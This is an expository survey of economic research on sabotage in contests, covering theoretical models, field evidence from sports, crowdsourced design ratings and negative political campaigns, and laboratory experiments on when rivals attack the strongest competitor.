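Sabotage reduces each abler contestant's output by seven times as much as the less able contestant's. It also reverses the order of their payoffs, so the less able contestant ends up with the highest. Everyone now has the same chance of winning, so payoffs differ only because costs do. The abler contestants have a lower cost per unit of effort and sabotage, but they do twice as much of both, so each has a total cost of 62.5, compared with about 31 for the less able contestant.

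This reversal depends on how fast the cost of effort rises. Münster shows that ability lowers a contestant's payoff whenever the cost is a power of effort, such as its square or cube. If the cost grows exponentially, ability doesn't affect the payoff, and if the cost grows even faster, abler contestants do better.

The reversal matters most when people can choose whether to compete. Suppose each contestant in the table could earn 100 elsewhere. Without sabotage, the abler two would prefer the contest and the less able one would prefer the other job. With sabotage, these preferences reverse. A firm that holds a promotion contest to find its best employee might then attract only the worst candidates. Paying everyone a fixed 12.5 for taking part would be just enough to keep the abler contestants, but the less able one would also receive the money without needing it. Münster adds that people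 who expect their success to attract sabotage have less reason to acquire skills.

Amegashie suggests that this may explain why many politicians have poor prospects elsewhere in some countries where insults and character assassination are part of politics. He presents this as anecdote, and there are other plausible explanations, such as low pay or corruption.

For sabotage to equalize the contestants completely, their costs must also not differ too much. Under the formulas, with two abler contestants and one less able, the less able one's costs can be up to 2.5 times as high. The limit is 1.6 times with one abler contestant and two less able, and 1.25 times with ten contestants, five of them abler. Beyond these limits, the weaker contestants direct all their sabotage at the strongest, who still remains ahead. In Münster's general model, sabotage by the other contestants narrows the gap between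 two rivals but never reverses it, so an outstanding contestant keeps a better chance of winning than anyone else.

Some people are also easier to harm than others. A new employee, for example, depends on colleagues for information that a veteran already has. When Münster adds this difference to the simple version, the chance of winning depends only on how well a contestant withstands sabotage, not on ability at the job. He relates both results to psychological research on workplace bullying. Some studies found that victims were more punctual, accurate and conscientious than other employees, while others found that they were less assertive and worse at handling conflict. Psychologists have often explained the bullying of overachievers by group norms. Münster argues instead that overachievers are bullied because they are dangerous rivals for promotion, which would predict less bullying where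 colleagues aren't competing for the same job.

### Why sabotage fades in a crowd

An attack on one rival also helps all the others. According to Amegashie, Konrad calls this the dispersion effect. Without sabotage, adding contestants normally increases their total spending. Konrad showed that this may not hold when sabotage is possible, because the dispersion effect makes sabotage less worthwhile as the number of contestants grows. Where sabotage does occur, it may increase total spending on lobbying, so that the lobbyists use up more of the prize's value.

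The number of contestants alone can be a misleading guide to the risk of sabotage, because weak contestants gain little when the leader is sabotaged. Among ten equal contestants, as calculated earlier, destroying a unit of output is worth only about 11% as much as making one. Now suppose one contestant has an output of 60, another 50, and the other eight 40 each. For the contestant with 50, destroying a unit of the leader's output is worth 48% as much as making one (calculated for this report with the same S-shaped curve). A dominant leader therefore has much more reason to expect sabotage from its nearest rival than any contestant has in an even field of the same size.

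Each rival would also prefer that someone else attack the leader. In Münster's example with equalized chances, the equilibrium determines how much sabotage each contestant commits and suffers, but not who attacks whom, so the same total damage to the strongest contestant could come from one rival or several.

### Holding back and hiding strength

When a contest has several rounds, a strong contestant can reduce the danger by not appearing strong too early. Suppose three of the abler contestants from the table enter the last round with some output already counted. If they start level, each commits 5 units of sabotage and receives 5. If one starts with a lead of 6, the other two direct more of their sabotage at the leader, who receives 9 units while they receive 3 each. This cancels the lead, and each contestant wins a third of the time, so the leader gained nothing from the extra work. A lead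 of more than 7.5 partly survives, because the two rivals are already directing all their sabotage at the leader.

Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 2010 model by Gürtler and Münster in which players hold back in the early rounds for this reason. In a 2013 paper, Gürtler and Münster also assume that people suffer psychologically from being attacked. Contestants may then help their rivals early on, or sabotage themselves. In the example above, a contestant who starts the last round 6 units behind receives 1 unit of sabotage instead of 5 and still wins a third of the time. Anyone who dislikes being attacked would rather start behind than level. The result requires that no contestant has an unassailable lead before the last round, because sabotage would then be pointless.

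Chowdhury and Gürtler also report the main experimental test, by Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*. Three people competed over more than one round. Participants who were ahead at the start of the final round received more sabotage than the others, and the prospect of this made people work less before that round. Participants are similarly discouraged in experiments where they evaluate each other's work. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken also show that an organizer can reduce the problem by concealing intermediate results, because contestants then don't know whom to attack.

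A strong contestant can have a reason to hide their strength even from a single opponent. *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2006) models two employees who compete for a bonus in each of two periods. Each has either high or low ability and at first knows only their own. In each period an employee can work, sabotage the other, or do neither, and sabotage cancels the other's work. At the end of the first period, each sees what the other produced.

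Suppose an able employee produces 60 when working and 30 when idle, and a less able one produces 30 when working and 10 when idle (figures chosen here to satisfy Ishida's assumptions). A less able employee who faces an able one at work has the following chances of winning the bonus, with luck again following the S-shaped curve:

- 0.7% if idle
- 5% if working
- 12% if sabotaging

When two less able employees compete and one is working, the other can raise their chance of winning from 12% to 50% by either working or sabotaging, and Ishida assumes that working is less of a burden. A less able employee therefore wants to sabotage only an able opponent. Because working hard in the first period would reveal their ability and make them a target, able employees have a reason to be idle and look ordinary.

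Ishida proves that, under fairly plausible conditions, no combination of bonuses makes everybody work in both periods when sabotage is possible. An employer can prevent sabotage in two ways, but loses some effort either way. If most of the bonus money depends on the first period, employees have little to gain from sabotage in the second. Able employees then work in both periods, but less able ones may give up in the second. If most of the bonus money depends on the second period, less able employees work in both periods, but able ones may idle in the first to avoid standing out.

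Ishida calls the first scheme "fast track" and the second "late selection", and argues that fast track resembles common practice in American firms and late selection common practice in Japanese ones. Fast track would suit industries that depend on a few exceptional people, such as software and fashion, while late selection would suit those that need uniformly careful work, such as car making. The model is consistent with this difference between the countries, but Ishida doesn't test it against the other explanations he mentions, such as the lower mobility of Japanese workers.

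Lazear's proposal to keep competing employees apart also protects strong contestants. Lazear says that before the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T, its president usually came from a subsidiary, because candidates who all worked at head office seemed to sabotage each other more. Lazear and Chen also recommend hiring from outside, since it's harder to sabotage someone who hasn't yet joined the firm. Münster adds that people who rarely work together don't know which of their rivals is strongest, so separating them should make the best candidate more likely to win.

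### When the strongest is not the target

Pairing contestants does not fully protect the strong ones either, because a player can still sabotage someone in the other semi-final. In Amegashie and Runkel's knockout contest, described earlier, the strongest player may be the only one who does this.

Suppose four players value winning at 100, 80, 60 and 40. The first plays the third in one semi-final, the second plays the fourth in the other, and the higher effort wins each match. Without interference, the weakest player has almost no chance of reaching the final, and the strongest expects to gain 20 from the tournament. If the strongest puts about 5 units of effort into helping the weakest, the weakest beats the second player 71% of the time, and the strongest's expected gain rises to about 29, net of that effort. (These figures are this report's calculations from Amegashie and Runkel's equations,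 assuming a negligible reward for merely reaching the final.) None of the others can gain by doing the same. The weakest player, for example, expects to gain nothing in the final whoever its opponent is, so it has no reason to influence the other semi-final. The victim is still a strong player, the second-strongest, but the attack comes from the strongest.

In contests between teams, the best member to sabotage may be the weakest. Gürtler showed this in 2008 for teams in which each member's effort has diminishing returns and makes the other members more productive. Suppose a team's output is the square root of the product of its two members' contributions. If the members contribute 36 and 4, the team produces 12. Removing one unit from the stronger member's contribution lowers output to 11.8, while removing one from the weaker member's lowers it to 10.4. If the contributions were added instead,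 it would make no difference which member the other team sabotaged.

Gürtler and Münster's 2010 paper describes another exception, in which players in the early rounds of a contest may want to sabotage weak rivals to eliminate them. Contestants may also attack weaker rivals when several places earn a prize and only the last earns nothing, as described earlier.

How much each contestant is attacked also depends on how sabotage reduces output. For two contestants, *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* finds that sabotage can be heavier when they are close in productivity, and that the more productive one isn't necessarily attacked more. The one-per-cent rule helps explain why, since a 1% cut in the rival's output is worth the same to both contestants and is worth most when they are level. In the earlier model where damage removes a share of output, with a prize of 100 and equal sabotage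 costs, the two attack each other equally, choosing 11.5 units of sabotage each in an even contest but only 3.5 each if one has a 90% chance of winning (calculated for this report).

If an attack instead destroys a fixed number of units under the ratio rule, the leader gains more from sabotage than the trailing contestant, so the weaker one may be the main victim. Predictions about two-person contests therefore depend heavily on the type of damage. The argument that a third contestant should attack the stronger of two rivals doesn't depend on the ratio rule or a leader's advantage.

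### Evidence from judo, football and horse racing

The bowerbirds from the first section provide some of the clearest evidence that success attracts attacks. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2001 study by Madden in which bowers decorated with exaggerated numbers of berries suffered more destruction. Because the berries were added artificially, the extra attacks can't be explained by some other quality of the males that built the best bowers.

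In the 1,422 judo fights studied by Balafoutas and colleagues, lower-ranked fighters used penalized blocking tactics more, and higher-ranked fighters suffered them more. There was no significant difference between men and women. The pattern by rank agrees with Ishida's prediction for a less able contestant who faces an able one. It can't support Münster's explanation, because a judo fight has no third contestant. Weaker fighters may also block more just because their opponents attack more.

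In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues studied 765 matches in the top division of German football from 2005/06 to 2007/08. They measured inequality between the teams by betting odds, productive effort by each team's share of the successful tackles, and sabotage by its share of the fouls. Favourites relied more on successful tackles, and underdogs committed more of the fouls. Matches between unequal teams were also less intense.

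Prinz and colleagues suggest that favourites gain more from playing well and that teams that put more into either playing well or fouling put less into the other. But a weaker team usually has the ball less, which gives it more chances to foul. A tackle is also an attempt to stop the other side, so the line between the measures of productive effort and sabotage is less clear than those labels suggest.

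Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 British horse races, which are contests with many entrants. There were 2,564 alleged cases of interference, and 847 led to a guilty verdict, or about nine for every 100 races. The extra weight in handicap races made the highest-ranked horse less likely to win, as the organizers intended. There was also more interference in those races, which seems closer to the prediction that close rivals sabotage each other most than to the prediction that everyone attacks the strongest. However, the figures compare types of race and don't show how strong the victims were. Jockeys can interfere only with nearby horses, so the number of runners matters less than the dispersion effect would suggest.

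### Zero stars for the best designers

The most detailed evidence comes from Threadless, a company that holds weekly T-shirt design contests in which members rate the entries from zero to five stars. Members who enter a contest can rate their rivals anonymously, so they can easily sabotage a good design by giving it zero stars. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analyzed 38 million ratings of about 154,000 designs by about 75,000 people over ten years.

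A zero might also be an honest opinion, so Riedl and colleagues compared each person's ratings in weeks when that person had entered the contest with their ratings in weeks when they hadn't. They also compared ratings of the same design by competitors and non-competitors. These comparisons control for harsh critics and bad designs.

On average, competitors were 0.8 percentage points less likely than outsiders to give zero stars. This roughly fits Konrad's argument, since a typical contest had about 400 entries and marking one down does little for anyone else. Skilled designers, however, were up to 6% more likely to give other skilled designers zero stars when competing against them, while remaining lenient towards weak ones. Less skilled designers also marked down the best designers, though by less, and relied more on giving their own work five stars.

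A change in the prize suggests that these ratings were strategic. In 2005 Threadless raised the prize from $500 to $1,000 without notice. Over the next six months, competitors became 2.2 percentage points more likely, relative to outsiders, to give a rival zero stars, even though the quality of the designs had risen. Riedl and colleagues estimate that, without sabotage, a different design would have won 12% of contests and 25% of close ones.

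The abler contestants in Münster's model stay away, but the best designers kept entering. After receiving one standard deviation more sabotage, designers in the most skilled fifth were 12% more likely to enter the next contest, while those in the least skilled fifth were 16% less likely. Riedl and colleagues think that skilled designers find fierce competition engaging. They also had less to lose than an employee whose colleagues are undermining their work, because a few unfair ratings made them lose only one week's contest and they could enter again the next week.

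## Negative campaigning and attacks that cost the attacker support

Designers on Threadless could mark down a rival's work anonymously, but candidates for office usually attack each other in public, in front of the voters who choose the winner. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of an advertisement the Conservative Party broadcast before the 1997 British general election, which gave the Labour leader, Tony Blair, demonic eyes. Because such sabotage is legal and researchers can count each side's advertisements, campaigns are one of the few contests with good data on both effort and sabotage. Voters may also think less of a candidate who attacks, an effect known as backlash that the earlier models left out.

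### Dividing a campaign budget

*Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) models an election for a single office in which each candidate divides a budget between positive and negative messages. Positive messages win over undecided voters. Negative messages drive away some of the rival's supporters, but also some of the attacker's own. With two candidates, the front-runner sends more positive messages and fewer negative ones than the rival.

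A simplified version, worked out here, shows why. Suppose a candidate who spends the whole budget on positive messages wins half the undecided voters. Spending it all on attacks makes 20% of the rival's supporters and 10% of the attacker's own stay home. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, with a quarter of the budget producing half the full effect. Each candidate wants the largest possible lead.

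Suppose the front-runner has 45% support and the rival has 35%. If the front-runner launches an all-out attack, the rival loses 7 points and the front-runner loses 4.5, a net gain of 2.5. If the rival launches the same attack, the front-runner loses 9 points and the rival loses 3.5, a net gain of 5.5. The rival gains more from attacking because the front-runner has more supporters to lose and the rival has fewer.

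| Front-runner's support | Rival's support | Undecided | Share of front-runner's budget spent on attacks | Share of rival's budget spent on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 20% | 6% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 26% | 59% |
| 55% | 25% | 20% | 0% | 42% |

According to *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*, candidates in Skaperdas and Grofman's model campaign more positively when more voters are undecided. In the first two rows, both candidates attack more when fewer voters are undecided. In the third row, the front-runner doesn't attack at all, because it would lose more supporters to the backlash than its rival would lose to the attack.

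In a three-way race, Skaperdas and Grofman find that no candidate attacks the weaker of its two opponents, so every attack is either by or against the front-runner. A candidate who trails far behind, and can only act as a spoiler, campaigns positively. If the candidates have 45%, 40% and 10% of the vote, an attack by the third on the first mainly helps the second, and the third also loses some of its few supporters. Münster's weaker contestants face no such backlash, and they put all their sabotage into the strongest rival.

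### Personal qualities and money

Harrington and Hess (1996), in *A Spatial Theory of Positive and Negative Campaigning*, place candidates and voters on a line from left to right. Positive messages change how voters see the candidate's own position, and negative messages change how they see the rival's. The candidate with less attractive personal attributes runs the relatively more negative campaign.

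Here is one way this can happen, using numbers chosen for this report. Voters place candidate A at 40 and candidate B at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a voter's dislike of a candidate equals the square of the distance from the voter to that candidate. If B's personal qualities are better than A's by enough to offset 200 units of dislike, the undecided voter is at 45 instead of 50, which is 5 points from A and 15 from B. If A moves one point closer to this voter, the voter's dislike of A falls by 9. If A makes B look one point more distant, the voter's dislike of B rises by 31, so A gains more from attacking. B gains more from a positive campaign, because moving one point closer reduces the voter's dislike of B by 29, while making A look one point more distant raises the voter's dislike of A by only 11.

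Being behind in money can instead make a candidate attack less. In Soubeyran's *Contest with Attack and Defence* (2005), an early version of an article published in 2009, each candidate divides a fixed budget between promoting its own image and attacking the rival's. In his main example, if voters respond equally to promotion and attack, the poorer candidate spends a smaller share of its budget on attacks than the richer one. With budgets of 1 and 4, and effects that grow with the square root of spending, the poorer candidate spends a third of its budget on attacks and the richer one two-thirds.

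In Soubeyran's model, a candidate's chance of winning follows the ratio form, which gives the candidate with the better image more reason to attack, as it did for leaders earlier in this report. Soubeyran also assumes that attacking does not harm the attacker's own image. If it did, the candidate with the better image would have more support to lose, and so a reason to hold back.

### Adding backlash to the condition for sabotage

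With backlash, the earlier condition for the best amount of sabotage becomes

(gain from damaging the rival − loss from backlash) × V = cost of the last unit

where the gain and the loss are changes in the attacker's chance of winning. If the loss is the larger of the two, even a free attack is a mistake.

Suppose two candidates are in an even contest under the simple ratio rule, with a prize of 100, and an attack cuts the rival's support by 3% and the attacker's own by 1%. By the one-per-cent rule, the damage to the rival is worth 0.75 to the attacker, and the backlash reduces that gain by 0.25. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.5. Without the backlash, the limit would be 0.75.

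Backlash does more harm to an attacker when there are more candidates, because the attacker loses ground to all of them but gains on only one. The same attack is worth about 0.11 with three equal candidates and nothing with four (calculated here). Among n equal candidates, an attack has value only if the percentage it cuts from the target's support is more than n − 1 times the percentage it cuts from the attacker's own. Konrad's limit on the number of candidates is much tighter here than for attacks without backlash, which always had some value before subtracting their cost.

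A candidate with a fixed budget also has to compare the attack with a positive advertisement that costs the same. The attack helps as much as an advertisement that raises the candidate's own support by 2% in the two-way race, or by 0.5% in the three-way race.

### What attacks do to votes

*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Lau, Sigelman and Rovner (2007) in which negative campaigns did not seem to win votes or reduce turnout, though voters may remember them better. One reason attacks do not seem to win votes is that people often keep voting for a candidate they have come to think less of. An average across studies can also hide cases in which attacks work well and others in which they backfire.

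Galasso and colleagues tested attacks in the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, an Italian town of about 55,000 people. Armando Lamberti, who was challenging the incumbent, let them run part of his campaign. In the three weeks before the vote, 20 volunteers knocked on doors and left leaflets. They took a positive message about Lamberti to 18 randomly chosen precincts and a message attacking the incumbent to another 18. The remaining 19 precincts received neither.

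The other main challenger, who had neither attacked nor been attacked, did 3.7 percentage points better in the precincts that received the attack than in those that received the positive message, a difference of about an eighth of his average vote. Controlling for the previous election's results and the make-up of the electorate lowers the estimate to 2.7 points. The incumbent lost 0.4 points and Lamberti 0.8, but with only 36 precincts, neither change is distinguishable from chance.

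These losses are too small to account for the third candidate's gain. If the shares add up to 100, about 2.5 of the 3.7 points came from minor candidates whom nobody had attacked, so the estimate may overstate the effect. Galasso and colleagues also could not rule out tactical voting. Lamberti finished a distant third, so voters who had turned against the incumbent may have chosen the challenger more likely to win. The attack was also mild. In a survey after the election, 35% of voters in precincts that received it thought Lamberti's campaign was negative, compared with 23% in precincts that received the positive message.

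To remove tactical voting and party loyalty, Galasso and colleagues ran an online experiment with 2,971 people, set in an invented town. Actors played candidates of similar age and background who belonged to no national party. The incumbent always gave a positive speech. One challenger gave either a positive speech or an attack on the incumbent, which the actor delivered calmly or while shouting and pounding the table. Some participants also saw a second challenger, whose speech was always positive. The table shows the percentage who preferred each candidate.

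| Race | First challenger's speech | First challenger | Incumbent | Second challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | Positive | 54 | 46 | – |
| Two candidates | Calm attack | 46 | 54 | – |
| Two candidates | Aggressive attack | 32.5 | 67.5 | – |
| Three candidates | Positive | 29.4 | 34.7 | 35.9 |
| Three candidates | Calm attack | 17.0 | 30.0 | 53.0 |
| Three candidates | Aggressive attack | 14.9 | 30.7 | 54.4 |

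With two candidates, the attack increased the incumbent's vote. With three, nearly all the voters the attacker lost went to the other challenger, and the incumbent's share did not change significantly. Participants also judged the attacker to be more extreme and less likely to run a successful town government.

The experiment comes close to the choice between effort and sabotage, because a candidate has one speech and can use it either way. Attacking was the worse choice in both races. However, the attacker also gave up the chance to present a programme, which may explain part of the 8-point loss in the two-candidate race. Participants had no earlier attachment to any candidate and could not abstain, so the effects are probably larger than in a real campaign. A real attacker can also hope that some of the rival's supporters will stay at home.

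### More candidates and more money

In Soubeyran's model, candidates attack less when there are more of them, even without backlash. In his example with N equal candidates who each want the largest share of the vote, each spends 1/(N + 1) of its budget on attacks, which is a third with two candidates and a tenth with nine.

*Negative Advertising and Political Competition* (Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, 2016) studies American primary elections below the presidential level. Races with more than two candidates had fewer negative advertisements than two-candidate races. This agrees with the prediction, though primaries with many candidates may differ in other ways, such as having no strong incumbent.

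Donations, by contrast, seem to push campaigns toward attacks. Lagziel, Raveh and Zhang (2025), in *Do campaign contributions fuel political sabotage?*, matched donations to 564 candidates for state governor with about 3.5 million television advertisements from 2002 to 2020. They counted advertisements that attacked an opponent as negative, but not those that promoted the candidate or contrasted the two. When donations in the preceding week were one standard deviation higher, negativity rose by about 7%, for example from 30 attacks per 100 advertisements to about 32.

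A candidate who has decided to attack may raise money for that purpose, so a correlation between donations and attacks would not show that donations cause attacks. Lagziel and colleagues therefore used changes in donations that the candidate had little control over, combining the state's limits on contributions with donations to the candidate's whole party on each date. Their method also removes the effects of anything common to every candidate on the same day. It may not remove the effects of an event such as a scandal in one party, which could bring the other party more donations and give its candidates more to attack.

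In their model, the result comes from diminishing returns. Candidates first spend on building their own support, and once they have won the easiest undecided voters, they put a growing share of each extra dollar into attacks. Positive advertisements still outnumber negative ones in the data. The model includes backlash and assumes that a negative message has a greater effect than a positive one at the margin.

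Campaigns also become more negative when the office is more valuable. Lagziel, Lehrer and Raveh (2024), in *Resource Windfalls and Political Sabotage*, studied American states' oil income, which gives a governor more to spend and more opportunities for private gain. They estimated this windfall from each state's oil reserves and the world price, and compared it with 5.2 million ads for candidates for governor. A windfall one standard deviation larger raised negativity by about 10%, mostly in close races and more corrupt settings. In their model, attacks respond more strongly to money than positive messages do. With exponents of 0.5 for attacks and 0.25 for positive messages, an increase in the prize that doubled spending on positive messages would multiply spending on attacks by 2.8 (calculated here).

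The value of office also depends on how long a politician can hope to keep it. In *Can term limits reduce political sabotage?*, Minchuk and Raveh predict that total sabotage may fall when term limits prevent an incumbent from serving again. They support this prediction with data on nearly 7 million advertisements from governors' races between 2000 and 2020.

### Backlash outside elections

A saboteur in any contest can reduce backlash by acting secretly or through someone else. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision lifted restrictions on campaign advertising by outside groups in the United States, candidates have left many of their attacks to such groups. Galasso and colleagues cite research showing that these attacks cause less backlash. After the 2016 Democratic convention, 14 of the 15 advertisements released by Priorities USA Action, a group supporting Hillary Clinton, attacked Donald Trump,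 and 11 of 13 from a group supporting Trump attacked Clinton.

Observers also have to be able to affect the result. In an election, voters who disapprove of an attack can vote against the attacker. A runner who trips a rival and finishes first keeps the win unless officials disqualify them, however much the crowd objects. In a war or a race to build something, disapproval matters only if it leads to a penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of an ally. These penalties are harder to predict than the loss of a few percentage points in an election, but may be much more severe.

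The gain to bystanders carries over more easily, because it does not depend on anyone disapproving of the attack. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe advertisements by the soup maker Progresso pointing out that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing the flavouring MSG. Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4% to 5%, but some of those customers may have switched to another company that had paid nothing for the campaign.

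Political attacks can also do some good, which is rarely true of physical sabotage, such as employees wrecking each other's work. Voters can learn about a candidate's record from an accurate attack. Soubeyran cites Kahn and Kenney's study of the 1990 Senate elections, in which relevant criticism encouraged people to vote and mudslinging discouraged them. Voters can therefore lose useful information if a rule suppresses every attack.

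In Soubeyran's model, candidates have fixed budgets and gain nothing from unspent money, so all they give up by attacking is the positive message they could have bought instead. A firm or a government can keep what it doesn't spend on sabotage, so it needs a larger gain to justify an attack than a candidate with money left in the last week of a campaign.

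## Experiments on sabotage and the urge to destroy

Nobody knows exactly what an election is worth to a candidate or what an attack costs. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize, the cost of every action and the rule for winning. The experimenter can then calculate the equilibrium and see whether people sabotage as much as the models predict.

The most detailed comparison comes from Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Laboratory Experiment*. They put 336 students into groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, one participant acted as an employer and offered the other three a contract with total wages of 300 or 600 "talers" (the laboratory currency, at 200 to the euro). The employer also chose a gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 talers between the winner's wage and each loser's wage.

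Each worker then chose an effort e from 0 to 100, which cost e²/70, and a level of sabotage s from 0 to 50, which cost s²/20. A unit of sabotage lowered each rival's output by one unit. Luck raised or lowered output by up to 60 units, with every amount equally likely, and the worker with the highest output earned the winner's wage.

One more unit of effort or sabotage puts a worker one unit further ahead of both rivals. Near equilibrium, this raises the chance of winning by 1/120. If the gap between the wages is Δ, the last unit of each should cost Δ/120, which gives

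e = 7Δ/24

s = Δ/12

The table compares these predictions with behavior estimated from Harbring and Irlenbusch's regressions. The estimates, calculated for this report, are for neutral instructions and the lower wage total, halfway through a session.

| Wage gap | Effort predicted | Effort estimated | Sabotage predicted | Sabotage estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 48 | 14 | 28 | 4 | 9.4 |
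| 96 | 28 | 34 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 144 | 42 | 38 | 12 | 11.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 42 | 16 | 13.2 |

Participants sabotaged more than the model predicts when the gap between prizes was small and less when it was large. Sabotage rose with the gap, as Lazear's theory says, but only about half as steeply as predicted. Effort rose a little over a third as steeply as predicted. Output per worker therefore grew only from about 9 to 15 units between the smallest and largest positive gaps, while the model predicts that it would quadruple.

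Participants also chose slightly too much sabotage relative to effort. At the largest gap, the last unit of sabotage cost about 1.32 talers and the last unit of effort about 1.19, though each improved the chance of winning equally. Shifting a little spending from sabotage to effort would have given them the same chance for less money.

When the wage total was higher, workers each put in about nine more units of effort, but they didn't sabotage any less. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that working harder rewards the employer and also improves the worker's own chance of winning, whereas giving up sabotage would only reward the employer. The additional output was worth only about 71 talers to the employer, while the higher wages cost 90 (calculated here).

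### Calling it sabotage, and talking about it

The neutral instructions asked workers to choose "number A" and "number B". In another version, the instructions referred to employers and employees and called the destructive activity "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units. Under equal wages, where sabotage couldn't earn a worker anything, it fell from 5.7 to 2.3. Under unequal wages it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A moral label seems to discourage sabotage more when there is nothing to gain from it.

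Letting all four participants exchange written messages had a larger effect. Sabotage fell to 4.4 units, and in nearly half the rounds employers offered the higher wage total split equally. With messages, the higher wage total brought an average output of 38.9 units per worker and earned the employer about 170 talers a round. The contract that is best in theory, with the lower total and the largest wage gap, would have earned 126 talers if everyone had behaved as predicted (both taler figures are calculated here). Messages stopped making a difference in the last round, so the restraint depended on having another round to come.

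Employers seem to have anticipated the danger of sabotage. They offered unequal wages about 85% of the time when sabotage was impossible and 59% of the time when it was possible. Falk, Fehr and Huffman (2008) had found something similar in an experiment with two workers, each of whom could destroy all of the other's output or none of it. Workers destroyed output less often when the gap between prizes was small, and employers chose smaller gaps when sabotage was possible, consistent with Lazear's argument for compressing pay.

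Earlier experiments had left the effect of the prize gap less clear. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection* (2005), four workers competed, and effort and sabotage both rose with the winner's prize. But a larger winner's prize also raised the total paid out, so either change could have caused the increases. Sabotage was also higher when a participant set the prizes than when the experimenters fixed them, even though the workers' incentives depend only on the prizes.

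Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, varied the number of contestants and the share of them who won a prize. Their model predicts that neither matters. When luck is spread evenly over a fixed range, one more unit of output raises the chance of a prize by the same amount however many rivals there are, because a larger field makes a close finish more likely for anyone near the cut-off. In the experiment, the number of contestants had virtually no effect, but the share of winners mattered somewhat, and people seemed to work hardest when winners and losers were balanced.

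### When the model says always sabotage

Harbring and colleagues ran the three-player contest described in the first section. The winner received 1,500 talers and each loser 500, with 1,200 talers to the euro. A player could sabotage a rival by paying 5 talers to add 0.4 to the rival's cost per unit of effort. "Underdogs" had a cost of effort 40% higher than "favourites".

The model predicts that everyone should sabotage both rivals in every round. If three equal players all refrain from sabotage, each expects to gain 111 talers from the contest after paying for effort. A player who sabotages both rivals raises this by 48 talers after the cost of the attack, and if the other two are already sabotaging, joining in is still worth 32 (calculated here). When all three sabotage, each expects 101 talers, which is the original 111 minus the 10 spent on attacks.

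| Group | Who sabotaged | Predicted | Observed, culprit hidden | Observed, culprit revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal players | Each player | 100% | 48% | 54% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourites | 100% | 58% | 39% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Underdog | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | Favourite | 100% | 50% | 61% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdogs | 100% | 70% | 49% |

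The percentages are the share of opportunities to sabotage that players took. When saboteurs' identities were hidden, everyone sabotaged everyone in at most 12% of contests. The equal players' 48% is about what random choice would produce, but other patterns aren't random. Sabotage increased over the first ten rounds and then settled, and players chose their targets with some care. Underdogs attacked a lone favourite 74% of the time, but attacked each of two favourites only 50% of the time, perhaps because they thought they had little chance of beating both. Favourites attacked each other somewhat more often than they attacked an underdog.

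Equal players chose an average of 123 units of effort, well above the 79 predicted in the equilibrium with full sabotage. Because players sabotaged less than predicted, effort cost less than it would have in that equilibrium, but allowing for this raises the prediction only to about 93 units (calculated here from the average cost).

Being sabotaged seems to reduce effort more than starting at a disadvantage. Harbring and colleagues compared groups in which two players had a cost of 2.4 per unit and the third had 2.8. The third player worked less than the others if the higher cost came from sabotage by both rivals, but slightly more if they had started with the higher cost and had not been sabotaged. In the model, the reason for the higher cost should make no difference. The comparison involves few cases, and a minority of players responded to sabotage by working as hard as they could, even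 when that cost more than the prize was worth.

In three further versions of the experiment, with 90 other students, players learned who had sabotaged them. Sabotage then fell in both kinds of unequal group, because the two players of the same type sabotaged less. It did not fall in groups of three equal players. Players were also more likely to sabotage someone who had sabotaged them in the previous round.

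Players retaliated more widely when they didn't know who had sabotaged them, so an innocent player could be punished for someone else's attack. In contests between two favourites and an underdog, a favourite sabotaged by one rival went on to sabotage both rivals 46% of the time if the culprit was hidden and 21% if the culprit was known.

Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared pairs that stayed together with pairs that changed after each contest. Participants did a real task instead of choosing a number to stand for effort. In constant pairs, people sabotaged each other less often but did more damage when they did. An average level of sabotage would hide these opposite effects. Performance was also lower in constant pairs because the less able participants did worse.

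### Ratings by rivals and contests for status

Workers who expect sabotage may stop trying before anyone sabotages them. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) tested this with a clerical task in which participants judged the quantity and quality of one another's work. Participants could improve their own rank by under-reporting a rival's work, which, according to Amegashie, had no downside for them. The prospect of unfair ratings discouraged people from working.

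In the model with separate costs and damage subtracted from output, sabotage doesn't reduce effort, but a dishonest rating can. Suppose a rival reports only 60% of whatever a worker produces. An additional unit of work then adds just 0.6 to measured output, so if the gap in measured output decides the contest, the reward for working harder falls by 40%. A rival who always took off ten units would leave that reward unchanged. Organizers who rely on ratings by competitors therefore need to know whether the bias grows with the amount of work.

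Contests can attract sabotage even without prize money. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) studied people who received a flat wage and learned how their performance ranked against others'. Some paid to damage other people's work, though a better rank earned them no money. The opportunity for sabotage sharply reduced performance. Giving participants a shared group identity discouraged sabotage among peers but, as Amegashie reports, increased rivalry within the group.

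### Paying to destroy

In a money-burning game, one participant can give up some money to destroy some of another's. Nobody receives the destroyed money, and there is no contest. Chowdhury and Gürtler call this behavior "nastiness" rather than sabotage.

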